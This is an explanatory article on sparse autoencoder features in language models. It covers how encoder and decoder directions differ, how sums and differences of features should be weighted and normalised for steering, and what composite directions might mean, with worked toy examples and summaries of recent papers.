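# Sums and differences of sparse autoencoder features: what composite directions mean and how to compare them

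## Sparse autoencoders and the directions they give

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For each piece of text the model processes, the SAE re-expresses that activity as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a fixed direction and an activation strength that varies with the input. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists some features that earlier work found in language models, including features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script.

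Feature directions are vectors, so people add related ones to get a broader detector or a stronger effect on the model's output, and subtract one from another to get a contrast such as "formal minus casual". A composite direction is any weighted sum of feature directions, with positive or negative weights. It is easy to compute but much harder to interpret, because of where the feature directions come from.

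### Activations and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token at every layer. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, interpretability researchers most often study a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It has no preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason to expect any single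 coordinate to mean anything, so researchers who want to find concepts have to look for directions in the space.

The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, so the norm of (0.6, 0.8) is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so (2, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.2. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by both norms, here 1.2 / (2 × 1) = 0.6, and it depends only on the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

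The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) split it into two claims. The first is that a model's activations break down into features that can be understood separately. The second is that each feature has a direction, so several features active at once appear as a weighted sum of their directions. The best-known support comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", though they cite this result with a "but see" reference. The hypothesis has known exceptions. Hindupur and colleagues point to days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle in a two-dimensional plane, so no single direction captures them.

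A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. It can do so if the directions are only nearly perpendicular, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with n. Representing more features than there are dimensions, using overlapping directions, is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31.

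Overlapping features interfere with each other. When one switches on, the others appear to switch on slightly too. This does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

### What the autoencoder computes

If activations really are sparse sums of overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a one-layer transformer. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

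$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_{e,i}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $e_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, $b_d$ is a fixed baseline, $b_{e,i}$ is an offset that acts as a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature direction, one column of the decoder's weight matrix. Bricken and colleagues fix its length at 1, which is a convention, since doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ would give the same reconstruction. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total activation that keeps most features at zero.

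Later designs mostly change how the encoder enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. For example, the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released TopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B, a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Each SAE has 64K features, of which 50 or 100 are active on any token.

A made-up SAE with three features and two dimensions illustrates the equations. All its biases are zero, and the labels only make the example easier to follow.

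| Feature | Feature direction $d_i$ | Encoder vector $e_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, formal register | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| 2, legal text | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |
| 3, slang | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

Take the activation $x$ = (2.6, 0.8). The encoder's dot products are 2.0, 1.0 and −2.56, and ReLU turns the last one into 0. The decoder then computes

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0 × (−0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 0.8),

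which is the original vector. The reconstruction is itself a weighted sum of feature directions, and its weights can never fall below zero, so this SAE can add slang or leave it out but can't subtract it. In that sense every SAE reconstruction is already a composite direction plus a baseline. The difference from a composite that a researcher builds is who picks the weights. In a reconstruction the encoder picks them, for an activation that actually occurred.

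The encoder in this example fails when formal register and slang are both active at strength 1. The activation is then (0.2, −0.6), and the encoder returns 0.65 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 1, so the reconstruction is wrong. Three directions can share two dimensions only if features that interfere with each other are not active together.

Trained SAEs always reconstruct their inputs with some error. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings that each represent a whole scientific abstract as a single vector. With 9,216 features, 64 of them active per abstract, the squared error on computer-science papers was still about 12% of the error from always guessing the average embedding. The active features and the weights the encoder gave them do not capture the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

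It is also an open question whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues take no position. Hindupur and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that each encoder design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in the space, and that an SAE will miss concepts that break its assumption. A ReLU encoder, for instance, needs a flat boundary between a concept and everything else to isolate that concept. On this view, a feature direction partly reflects the choice of SAE, and so does any composite built from it.

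### Encoder directions and decoder directions

Every feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the encoder vector as reading from the residual stream to determine whether the feature is active, and the decoder vector as what the feature writes into the stream when it is active. Here, "feature direction" always means the decoder vector.

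A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ because feature directions overlap, and detecting each feature by a dot product with its decoder vector would count the overlap twice. If the toy SAE did this for the same activation (2.6, 0.8), formal register would come out at 2.6 and legal text at 2.2, and the reconstruction would overshoot to (3.92, 1.76). The encoder vectors in the table avoid this double counting. The one for legal text is perpendicular to the formal direction, so formal text alone doesn't activate the legal text feature. As a result, it doesn't point exactly along its own feature direction, and the cosine between the two is 1 / (1.25 × 1) = 0.8.

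O'Neill and colleagues measured this gap in the computer-science SAE described above and found a mean cosine of 0.57 between encoder and decoder vectors. The two were parallel at the start of training, so the gap developed during training. Features that closely resemble another feature showed a slight tendency toward a lower encoder–decoder cosine, which fits the explanation from interference. That SAE was trained on text embeddings rather than a residual stream, but Liu and Deng report the same kind of gap in language models. In SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the mean cosine is about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below the Gemma values throughout.

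*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn exactly the right decoder vector for a feature while its encoder almost never activates that feature, because TopK selects a different one. A good-looking decoder direction is therefore no evidence that the feature fires when it should. A composite of decoder directions is a vector to add to a model's activations. Using it as a detector instead, by taking dot products with activations, brings back the interference that the encoder had learned to avoid.

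### Steering, composites and differences of means

Adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs is called steering. With a direction $v$ and a coefficient $c$, the activation becomes

$$x' = x + c\,v$$

Steering the toy activation toward slang with $c$ = 2 gives (2.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−0.8, −0.6) = (1.0, −0.4). A negative coefficient pushes the activation the other way. Steering with a single feature amounts to raising its activation by hand, since, as O'Neill and colleagues show, raising $f_i$ by δ and then decoding changes the reconstruction by exactly δ$d_i$. In an example from the Qwen Team, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. They found a strongly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the reply stayed in English. They chose this case as an illustration and give no success rate, but it shows what people hope to get from a feature direction.

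A composite direction puts several features into $v$ at once:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, d_i$$

A sum composite has only positive weights. For example, formal register plus legal text, with both weights at 1, gives (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). A contrast composite has both positive and negative weights. For example, formal register minus slang gives (1, 0) − (−0.8, −0.6) = (1.8, 0.6).

A difference-of-means vector is an older way to get a contrast, and it needs no SAE. It is the model's average activation over a set of formal texts minus its average over a set of casual texts. If the formal texts average (2.2, 0.6) and the casual ones (0.4, 0), the vector is (1.8, 0.6). These numbers were chosen to match the contrast composite above, and a real model might not produce such a match. A related procedure, which the Qwen Team describe as a standard way to find features for steering, uses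 the SAE to compare each feature's average activation on the two sets of texts. It produces a ranked list of features, so someone still has to decide which to combine and with what weights.

### Two questions about composites

It is unclear whether an arbitrary sum or difference of feature directions means anything. Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones can be built, which would make composites a main use of a dictionary. Elhage and colleagues had earlier argued nearly the reverse, writing that "cat" and "car" are features, while cat+car and cat−car seem like "mixtures of features rather than features". Training an SAE doesn't settle the question, because it only rewards weighted sums that rebuild activations the model actually produced.

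There is some evidence that features combine less tidily than the equations suggest. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, took 200 nouns and added up to five adjectives to each, on the reasoning that "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and gain those of "yellow". In synthetic data, wide enough SAEs behaved this way. In language models, adding a compatible adjective switched off some of the noun's own features, although a yellow shovel is no less of a shovel. Their test concerns which features fire on a phrase, and a hand-built sum of directions could still steer well. But it does mean that one can't assume the sum of two features is what the model computes when both concepts are present. (TopK SAEs could never fully pass the test, since each new active feature has to displace an old one.)

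Comparing two composites at the same coefficient can be unfair because their norms may differ. Suppose someone steers with "formal plus legal" and with "legal plus slang", both at $c$ = 1, and finds that formal plus legal has the larger effect. We would expect this in the toy SAE. Both composites add two directions of length 1, but formal plus legal has a norm of 1.79, while legal plus slang is (−0.2, 0.2), with a norm of 0.28. The first is more than six times as long as the second, purely because of how the members overlap.

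Features whose decoder vectors have nearly the same norm can still differ greatly in how much they affect a model's predictions. Liu and Deng removed single features from running models, comparing features whose directions point at a coherent group of output words with features of similar norm that have no such target. Removing a word-linked feature shifted the predictions far more, with a median divergence of 0.02 to 0.38 depending on the layer, against 0.0001 to 0.005 for the other features. They didn't match how strongly the features were firing, which may explain some of the gap.

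## Choosing weights and normalising the result

Building a composite takes four steps.

1. Divide each member's decoder vector by its norm, which gives the unit direction $u_i = d_i / \|d_i\|$.
2. Choose a weight for each unit direction, with a minus sign for any feature to subtract.
3. Add up the weighted directions to get $v$, and record the norm of $v$ and its cosine with each member.
4. Keep that norm, or rescale $v$ to a chosen length.

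It is tempting to skip the first step and add the decoder vectors as they come. That does no harm in some SAEs and distorts the result in others, because a sum of raw decoder vectors is also a sum of unit directions:

$$\sum_i w_i\, d_i = \sum_i \big(w_i \|d_i\|\big)\, u_i$$

Each norm acts as an extra weight. Whether it means anything depends on how someone trained the SAE.

### Where decoder norms come from

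Bricken and colleagues could fix feature directions at length 1 because any positive factor $s$ can move between a direction and its activation without changing the reconstruction:

$$(s f_i)\left(\frac{d_i}{s}\right) = f_i\, d_i$$

In a ReLU SAE, multiplying a feature's encoder vector and offset by $s > 0$ multiplies its activation by $s$, and dividing its decoder direction by $s$ keeps the product of the two unchanged. The data therefore determine this product but not how the scale is split between activation and direction, which is called the scale ambiguity.

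This freedom to rescale becomes a practical problem when training penalises the total activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that an SAE could make the penalty arbitrarily small by scaling its encoder outputs down and its decoder vectors up, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. With $s$ = 0.01, an activation of 2 along a vector of length 1 becomes an activation of 0.02 along a vector of length 100, and the penalty falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Training needs a rule to prevent this, and *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes two.

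One rule forces every decoder column to have length 1. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) enforces it in a typical way. Before each update, it removes the part of the gradient that points along the column, which would only change the column's length. After the update, it rescales the column to length 1. The activations then hold all the scale. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, uses the same constraint and adds that interventions on a feature are well defined only under it. The constraint makes composites easy to build, because the raw columns are already unit directions and adding them weights every feature equally.

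The other rule leaves the norms free and changes the penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replaced the sum of activations with

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Longer columns now cost as much as smaller activations save, so inflating the decoder gains nothing. But the loss also gives no reason to prefer one norm over another. Where a column's norm ends up depends on where training started and the path it took. Anthropic starts all columns at the same norm, somewhere between 0.05 and 1, and lets them drift. Adding raw columns from such an SAE gives more weight to whichever ones drifted furthest out.

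Before analysis, Anthropic converts the SAE so that its columns have unit norm. It treats $f_i\|d_i\|$ as the feature's real activation, multiplies each encoder vector and offset by $\|d_i\|$, and divides each column by $\|d_i\|$. The converted SAE makes identical predictions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) changed the activation function and the shape of the penalty but kept the norm weighting and the conversion.

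The convention can differ even between SAEs from one laboratory. Anthropic left the decoder norms free in its Gated SAE but not in its TopK SAE. The norms also depend on how the SAE is trained. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on weight size, which shrinks free decoder columns but not columns that must have length 1. Folding the scaling of the training data back into the SAE's weights after training changes the norms too, so *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* normalises the decoder again after this step. The safest check is to compute the column norms of the SAE at hand. If they are all 1, raw columns and unit directions are the same.

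Rescaling each feature in a TopK SAE so that its decoder vector has unit norm may change which features fire, because rescaling a feature's activation can change whether it ranks among the largest. For a composite, it is enough to normalise copies of the decoder vectors and leave the SAE unchanged.

### Three weightings of the same two features

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, their raw columns have norms 3 and 1, and they typically fire at strengths 40 and 5, measured along unit directions. Three reasonable-looking ways to compute "feature 1 plus feature 2" then give quite different directions.

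| Weighting | Sum, in units of $u_1$ and $u_2$ | Cosine with feature 1 | Cosine with feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw columns | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Unit directions | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unit directions times typical activation | (40, 5) | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Someone who steers with the last composite is, for most purposes, steering with feature 1.

Normalising the sum afterwards doesn't correct the unequal weighting. The raw sum (3, 1) has a norm of √10 ≈ 3.16, and dividing by it gives (0.95, 0.32). Both coordinates shrink by the same factor, so the composite leans toward feature 1 as much as before. Equal weighting requires normalising each column before adding them. A paper that reports only that it used "normalised" composites therefore leaves out the more important information, which is whether the columns were normalised before they were added.

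Overlap between the members can hide an imbalance in their weights. If the two features had a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0, the raw sum would have cosines of 0.97 and 0.69 with them, and would look like a fair blend even though feature 1 still has three times the weight. It helps to read the cosines from the third step of the procedure alongside the weights, because each cosine depends on both how much of a feature went into the sum and how much the other members resemble it.

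The same problem occurs outside SAEs. *ORBIT* (2026) examines steering vectors that are extracted separately for different traits and then added. Their norms vary substantially from layer to layer, and the trait with the longest vector changes with depth. A plain sum could therefore mostly reflect one trait at one layer and another a few layers later.

So which weighting should one use? It depends on what the composite is for.

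Unit directions suit questions about concepts, such as what direction "formal" and "legal" give when combined with equal weight. They are a sensible default because the result doesn't depend on how the SAE divides scale between its activations and decoder vectors. In steering, they also push equally far along each feature's direction, although Liu and Deng's ablations showed that equal pushes need not have equal effects.

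Weighting by typical activation suits questions about what the model's activations look like when all the members are present. Features that normally fire weakly get small weights, and the composite is the change that would occur in the SAE's reconstruction if every member fired at its usual strength.

Using raw columns from an SAE with free norms corresponds to raising every reported activation by 1. The size of that unit varies between features for reasons unrelated to the data, so this choice seems useful only for working out what was done in an earlier experiment that used raw columns.

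One could also choose weights based on each feature's measured effect on the model's output, but *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that a linear decoder doesn't guarantee that these effects are additive.

### Measuring a typical activation

The first choice in weighting by activation is which tokens to average over. Suppose feature 1 fires at 40 on 1% of tokens and feature 2 fires at 5 on half of them. Averaged over the tokens where each is active, the weights are 40 and 5. Averaged over all tokens, they are 0.4 and 2.5, which makes feature 2 dominant instead of feature 1. The composite then has a cosine of 0.16 with feature 1 and 0.99 with feature 2. The first average measures how strongly a feature fires when it is active, and the second also accounts for how often it fires.

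Activations and directions must also come from the same version of the SAE. With raw norms of 3 and 1, the encoder would output activations of 13.3 and 5 for the two features above. Multiplying these by the raw columns gives the correct contributions of 40 and 5, because the scale ambiguity cancels in the product. If the same activations are multiplied by unit directions instead, the composite has cosines of 0.94 and 0.35 with the two features, which matches neither of the sensible weightings.

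The sparsity penalty also biases the measured activations downwards. For a single feature with a unit direction and a true strength $x$, training chooses the activation $f$ that minimises $(x - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = x - \lambda/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses the case where $\lambda$ = 1 and the true strength is 1, so the measured activation is 0.5, to explain why SAE reconstructions come out too small. Because the penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength. With $\lambda$ = 4, true strengths of 40 and 5 become 38 and 3, and the composite's cosine with the weaker feature drops from 0.12 to 0.08. Designs that replace this penalty with a gate or a threshold reduce the bias, according to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

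Many steering methods nevertheless choose and weight features by their activations on two contrasting sets of texts, as *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports in its review of the field. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, write out the usual formula:

$$v = \sum_{i \in P} \bar{f}_i^{\,+}\, d_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in N} \bar{f}_j^{\,-}\, d_j$$

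$P$ contains the selected features that are more active on the positive texts, and $N$ those that are more active on the negative texts. $\bar{f}^{\,+}$ and $\bar{f}^{\,-}$ are the average activations on the positive and negative texts. Each weight is the average on one set, not the difference between the two sets. A feature that averages 10 on the positive texts and 9 on the negative texts would therefore get weight 10 if selected, though it barely separates the two sets.

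Liu and colleagues found that the usual statistical scores are an imperfect guide to which features to include. They tested composites of 100 to 1,500 features on Gemma-2-2B. Success rates rose quickly with more features, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these random sets steered better than the top 100.

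They attribute this to SAEs often splitting one concept across several similar features, some of which get low scores. Their method adds features close to the top-ranked ones and multiplies each added feature's weight by its highest cosine with any of them. An added feature with an average activation of 10 and a cosine of 0.6 therefore gets a weight of 6. When features were ranked by difference in mean activation, this raised the success rate for steering sentiment in Llama-2-7B from 59.7% to 62.7%. It made almost no difference for reducing toxic output in Gemma-2-2B (73.77% against 73.79%). The comparison changes both which features are included and how they are weighted, so these figures don't show how much the reweighting contributes.

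### How long a sum or a difference is

The length of a composite follows from the weights and the cosines between its members. For two unit directions,

$$\|u_1 + u_2\|^2 = u_1 \cdot u_1 + u_2 \cdot u_2 + 2\, u_1 \cdot u_2 = 2 + 2\cos(u_1, u_2)$$

With $k$ unit directions there are $k$ terms equal to 1 and one cross term for every pair:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\Big\| = \sqrt{k + 2\sum_{i<j} \cos(u_i, u_j)} = \sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,r}$$

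where $r$ is the average pairwise cosine. Subtracting one direction from another flips the sign of the cross term:

$$\|u_1 - u_2\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(u_1, u_2)}$$

| Cosine between $u_1$ and $u_2$ | Length of $u_1 + u_2$ | Length of $u_1 - u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.45 |

These formulas explain why, in the toy SAE, formal plus legal (cosine 0.6) was so much longer than legal plus slang (cosine −0.96).

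The formula closely matches the norms that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report for real features in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They steered Qwen3-1.7B with a sum of three unit directions whose pairwise cosines were −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11. The formula gives √(3 + 2 × 0.33) = 1.91, which is the norm they report. Their three features for Gemma-2-2B are almost perpendicular, and the sum has a norm of 1.724, close to √3 ≈ 1.732. On Qwen, a coefficient of −500 therefore moved the activations by about 955, nearly twice as far as a single feature would at the same coefficient, so they compared the sum with a single feature at −1,000.

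Small cosines between members affect the length of the sum more as members are added. The sum of ten perpendicular unit directions has length 3.2, and an average pairwise cosine of 0.1 raises this to 4.4. For a hundred directions, the same average cosine raises the length from 10 to 33, because the part the members share grows in proportion to the number of members, $k$, while the rest grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$.

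With unequal weights, the squared length is $\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \cos(u_i, u_j)$. The same formula gives the squared length of an SAE's reconstruction, with the activations as weights. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) reports how much the cross terms contribute in several kinds of SAE trained on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features and a target of 40 active at a time. In the versions with separate encoder and decoder vectors, the magnitudes of the positive and negative cross terms added up to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. Much of this cancelled, leaving a net contribution of 15–25%, so treating features as perpendicular would be a poor approximation even for the combinations the SAE itself produces.

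### Differences between near-duplicates

When two unit directions have a cosine of 0.9, their difference has length 0.447. Rescaling it to length 1 multiplies the difference, and any error in it, by 1/0.447 ≈ 2.2. At a cosine of 0.99, the factor is 7.1.

Feature directions do contain error, in the sense that another training run would have produced somewhat different ones. Brzozowski and Chung note that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often arrive at quite different dictionaries. Suppose that a second run finds counterparts to both features, each with a cosine of 0.95 to the original. That sounds like a close match, but two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are 0.32 apart. If the two features shift independently, their difference shifts by about √2 × 0.32 ≈ 0.45, which is as long as the difference itself. After rescaling, the composite is a vector of length 1 with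 an error of length 1. The same shifts in a difference between perpendicular features would leave an error of 0.32 after rescaling. (Near-duplicates may well shift together from one run to the next, which would make the error smaller.)

Rescaling a difference to length 1 doesn't make its direction less accurate, since the signal and the error grow by the same factor, but it hides how short the difference was. A length of 0.45 indicates that the two features were similar, and steering with the unscaled difference at $c$ = 1 has a correspondingly small effect. After rescaling, the difference pushes the model as far as any other direction of length 1, and its error is scaled up too. It therefore makes sense to report the original length of every difference, and to rebuild short ones from a second SAE before relying on them.

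One can check for near-duplicate features before building a composite direction. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) computes each feature's highest cosine with any other feature in the dictionary and its average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours. The length of a contrast depends on the cosine between the two features being subtracted, which takes a single dot product to compute.

Unequal weights do more damage in differences than in sums, because the part that two similar features share cancels only when the weights are balanced. If two features have a cosine of 0.9 and typical activations of 40 and 5, subtracting the second from the first with those weights gives a direction that has a cosine of 0.998 with the first feature and 0.87 with the second. The result still points strongly toward the feature it was meant to subtract, because taking away 5 units of that feature removes only a little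 of what the two share. If both directions instead have unit length and equal weight, the cosine with the second feature is −0.22.

Normalising differences also changes which ones count as the same. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for relations such as country to capital by computing the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouping similar ones. Without normalisation, two differences matched only if they had the same direction and length, so the four points formed a parallelogram. Normalising first removed the length requirement, so the points could also form a trapezoid. The length of the difference between two unit vectors depends only on their cosine, so Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern could form a parallelogram only if both pairs had the same cosine. That seems a strict requirement for a relation between concepts.

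### Fixing the weights or fixing the length

Comparing composites with different numbers of members requires holding something constant, and there are several options. Suppose we replace a single unit direction of weight 0.2 with four perpendicular ones.

| What stays at 0.2 | Weight of each member | Length of the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.05 | 0.1 |
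| Length of the composite | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Keeping the sum of the weights constant is not the same as keeping the strength constant. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to explain features in words. It scales a feature's decoder vector to length 1, multiplies it by 0.2 times the average norm of the activations, and adds it to the model's activations while the model reads a prompt asking for an explanation. To get an explanation of two features at once, it gives the two directions equal coefficients that add up to 0.2, and describes this as keeping the total injection strength the same. But two perpendicular directions at 0.1 each have a combined length of √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.14, so the added vector is about 29% shorter than the one for a single feature.

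The shortfall probably mattered little here. Meng and colleagues tested single features at several strengths. On one of their test sets, the explanations agreed with reference descriptions 54.2% of the time at a strength of 0.1 and 56.1% at 0.2. Agreement dropped sharply only at 0.01, to 16.2%. This evidence is indirect because they trained a separate model for each strength, whereas the model that explained the pairs was trained only at 0.2.

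The size of the shortfall depends on the cosine. Two near-duplicate features with a cosine of 0.9, each weighted 0.1, have a combined length of 0.195, close to the full 0.2. An experiment that fixes the sum of the weights therefore pushes harder with similar features than with dissimilar ones, which could make similar features appear to combine better. The rule fails for contrasts, because weights of 0.1 and −0.1 add up to zero. Summing absolute values instead gives 0.2, but the difference between the same near-duplicates is then only 0.045 long.

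Fixing the length avoids these problems within one SAE, but units may also differ between SAEs. Anthropic, for example, multiplies its training activations by a constant so that their average norm equals the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. If the model's own activations have an average norm of 320, one unit of length in the SAE is five units in the model. The constant is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect a composite's direction, but using this SAE's activation strengths directly as steering weights will push the model only a fifth as far as intended.

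## What a sum of features means

The cosine between two feature directions determines how long their sum is, but not what the sum means. People who write "A plus B" may mean any of four things.

| Reading | Example | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | Coffee + star: a text that mentions both | Steering makes words about coffee and words about stars more likely, each about as much as its own feature does |
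| Compound | Coffee + star: Starbucks | Steering makes "Starbucks" much more likely than either feature does alone, and the sum is closer to the model's direction for Starbucks than to its direction for texts that mention coffee and stars separately |
| Shared part | Coffee + tea: hot drinks | Steering makes "cocoa" more likely, though neither feature is about cocoa, and effects specific to coffee or tea stay weak |
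| Pooled estimate | Three features that all fire on angry language: anger | At equal length, the sum steers better than its best member, and swapping in another anger feature changes little |

The sum of a coffee direction and a star direction is the same vector under the both-present and compound readings. The readings differ in where the model represents Starbucks and in what its later layers do with the sum. Those layers might turn coffee plus star into Starbucks even if the model's Starbucks direction points somewhere else. Steering with the sum can therefore give a different result from comparing its direction with the Starbucks direction.

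The shared-part reading depends on the number of members. Suppose every pair of unit directions has cosine $r$, and each direction consists of a shared component plus a remainder that is perpendicular to the shared component and to all the other remainders. Then the sum $v$ of $k$ directions has these cosines:

$$\cos(v, \text{shared component}) = \sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}} \qquad \cos(v, \text{any member}) = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

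| Members, with $r$ = 0.25 | Cosine with the shared component | Cosine with each member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

A sum of $k$ features is closer to their shared component than to the individual features once $k$ exceeds $1 + 1/\sqrt{r}$. This threshold is never below 2, so under these assumptions a sum of two features always resembles each feature at least as much as it resembles what they share. But ten features for different drinks could add up to something close to "drink".

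A pooled estimate and a shared part have the same geometry, but they differ in whether the remainders matter. The remainders of coffee and tea distinguish the two drinks, while the remainders of three anger features may be training noise or unimportant detail. Cosines alone can't distinguish these cases, so one has to look at behaviour.

### Asking a model to describe the sum

You can find out what a sum means by injecting it into one of the models that Meng and colleagues trained to explain features. To train their main model, they injected each feature's direction at layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B and fine-tuned only the later layers, using 48,000 features paired with existing explanations. The prompt is always the same and ends with "The target concept is:", so the injected direction is the only information the model gets about the feature. Before fine-tuning, its answers agreed with the existing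 explanations for 1–3% of the test features. Afterwards, they agreed for 52–81%, depending on the test set.

Each training example contained a single feature. The researchers then injected two features at once and printed seven results.

| One feature alone | The other feature alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| exhaustion and fatigue | deadlines and timeframes | deadlines and exhaustion |
| symptoms of conditions | assessment and assessment tools | assessment and symptom |
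| river names and descriptions | overflowing | river overflow |
| love and enthusiasm | coffee and its contexts | love of coffee |
| morning time | coffee and its contexts | morning coffee |
| fragrant scents and aromas | coffee and its contexts | coffee and its aroma |
| firmware updates and security | version numbers | software version numbers |

Two of the answers only list both concepts, while most of the others relate them to each other. The answers that relate them fit the both-present reading and the compound reading equally well. Love plus coffee is the same vector as coffee plus love, so the sum doesn't indicate which is the object of the other. The relation probably comes from the language model, because "love of coffee" is far more common in its training text than most other short phrases that combine the two ideas.

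The seven examples count against the shared-part reading for pairs, as the geometry would suggest. They also show that one feature in a pair doesn't have to dominate the other. We don't know how often this works, because Meng and colleagues selected the examples and give no success rate. The same coffee feature appears in three of the seven.

A better test would draw pairs at random and count how often the answer mentions both concepts, one or neither, but many of those pairs would be impossible to score. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from another layer of the same model by hand. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern, and the existing explanation was accurate for only 23. If those proportions are typical, only about one random pair in twenty has two coherent features, and all four readings require A and B to each mean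 something.

### Steering toward a compound

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, start from the difference between the both-present and compound readings. An ordinary SAE can represent "Starbucks" in two ways. It can give the company a feature of its own, or it can activate "star" and "coffee", which is also what it would do for a sentence that happens to mention both. Their alternative, PolySAE, keeps the usual encoder but adds a term to the decoder for every pair of active features:

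$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is a direction specific to the pair, and $\lambda_2$ is a learned coefficient. A similar term covers triples. Storing a separate vector for every pair of 16,384 features would be impractical, so for GPT-2 Small all the pair directions are built from the same 64 vectors.

For example, suppose coffee is (1, 0, 0), star is (0, 1, 0) and their pair direction is (0, 0, 1), and the product of their activations has a total coefficient of 1. Activations of 2 and 3 then give (2, 3, 2 × 3) = (2, 3, 6). Every weighted sum of coffee and star has a third coordinate of 0. The closest one, (2, 3, 0), has a cosine of only 0.52 with the full vector. If models represent compounds this way, a sum composite can at best partially match the compound.

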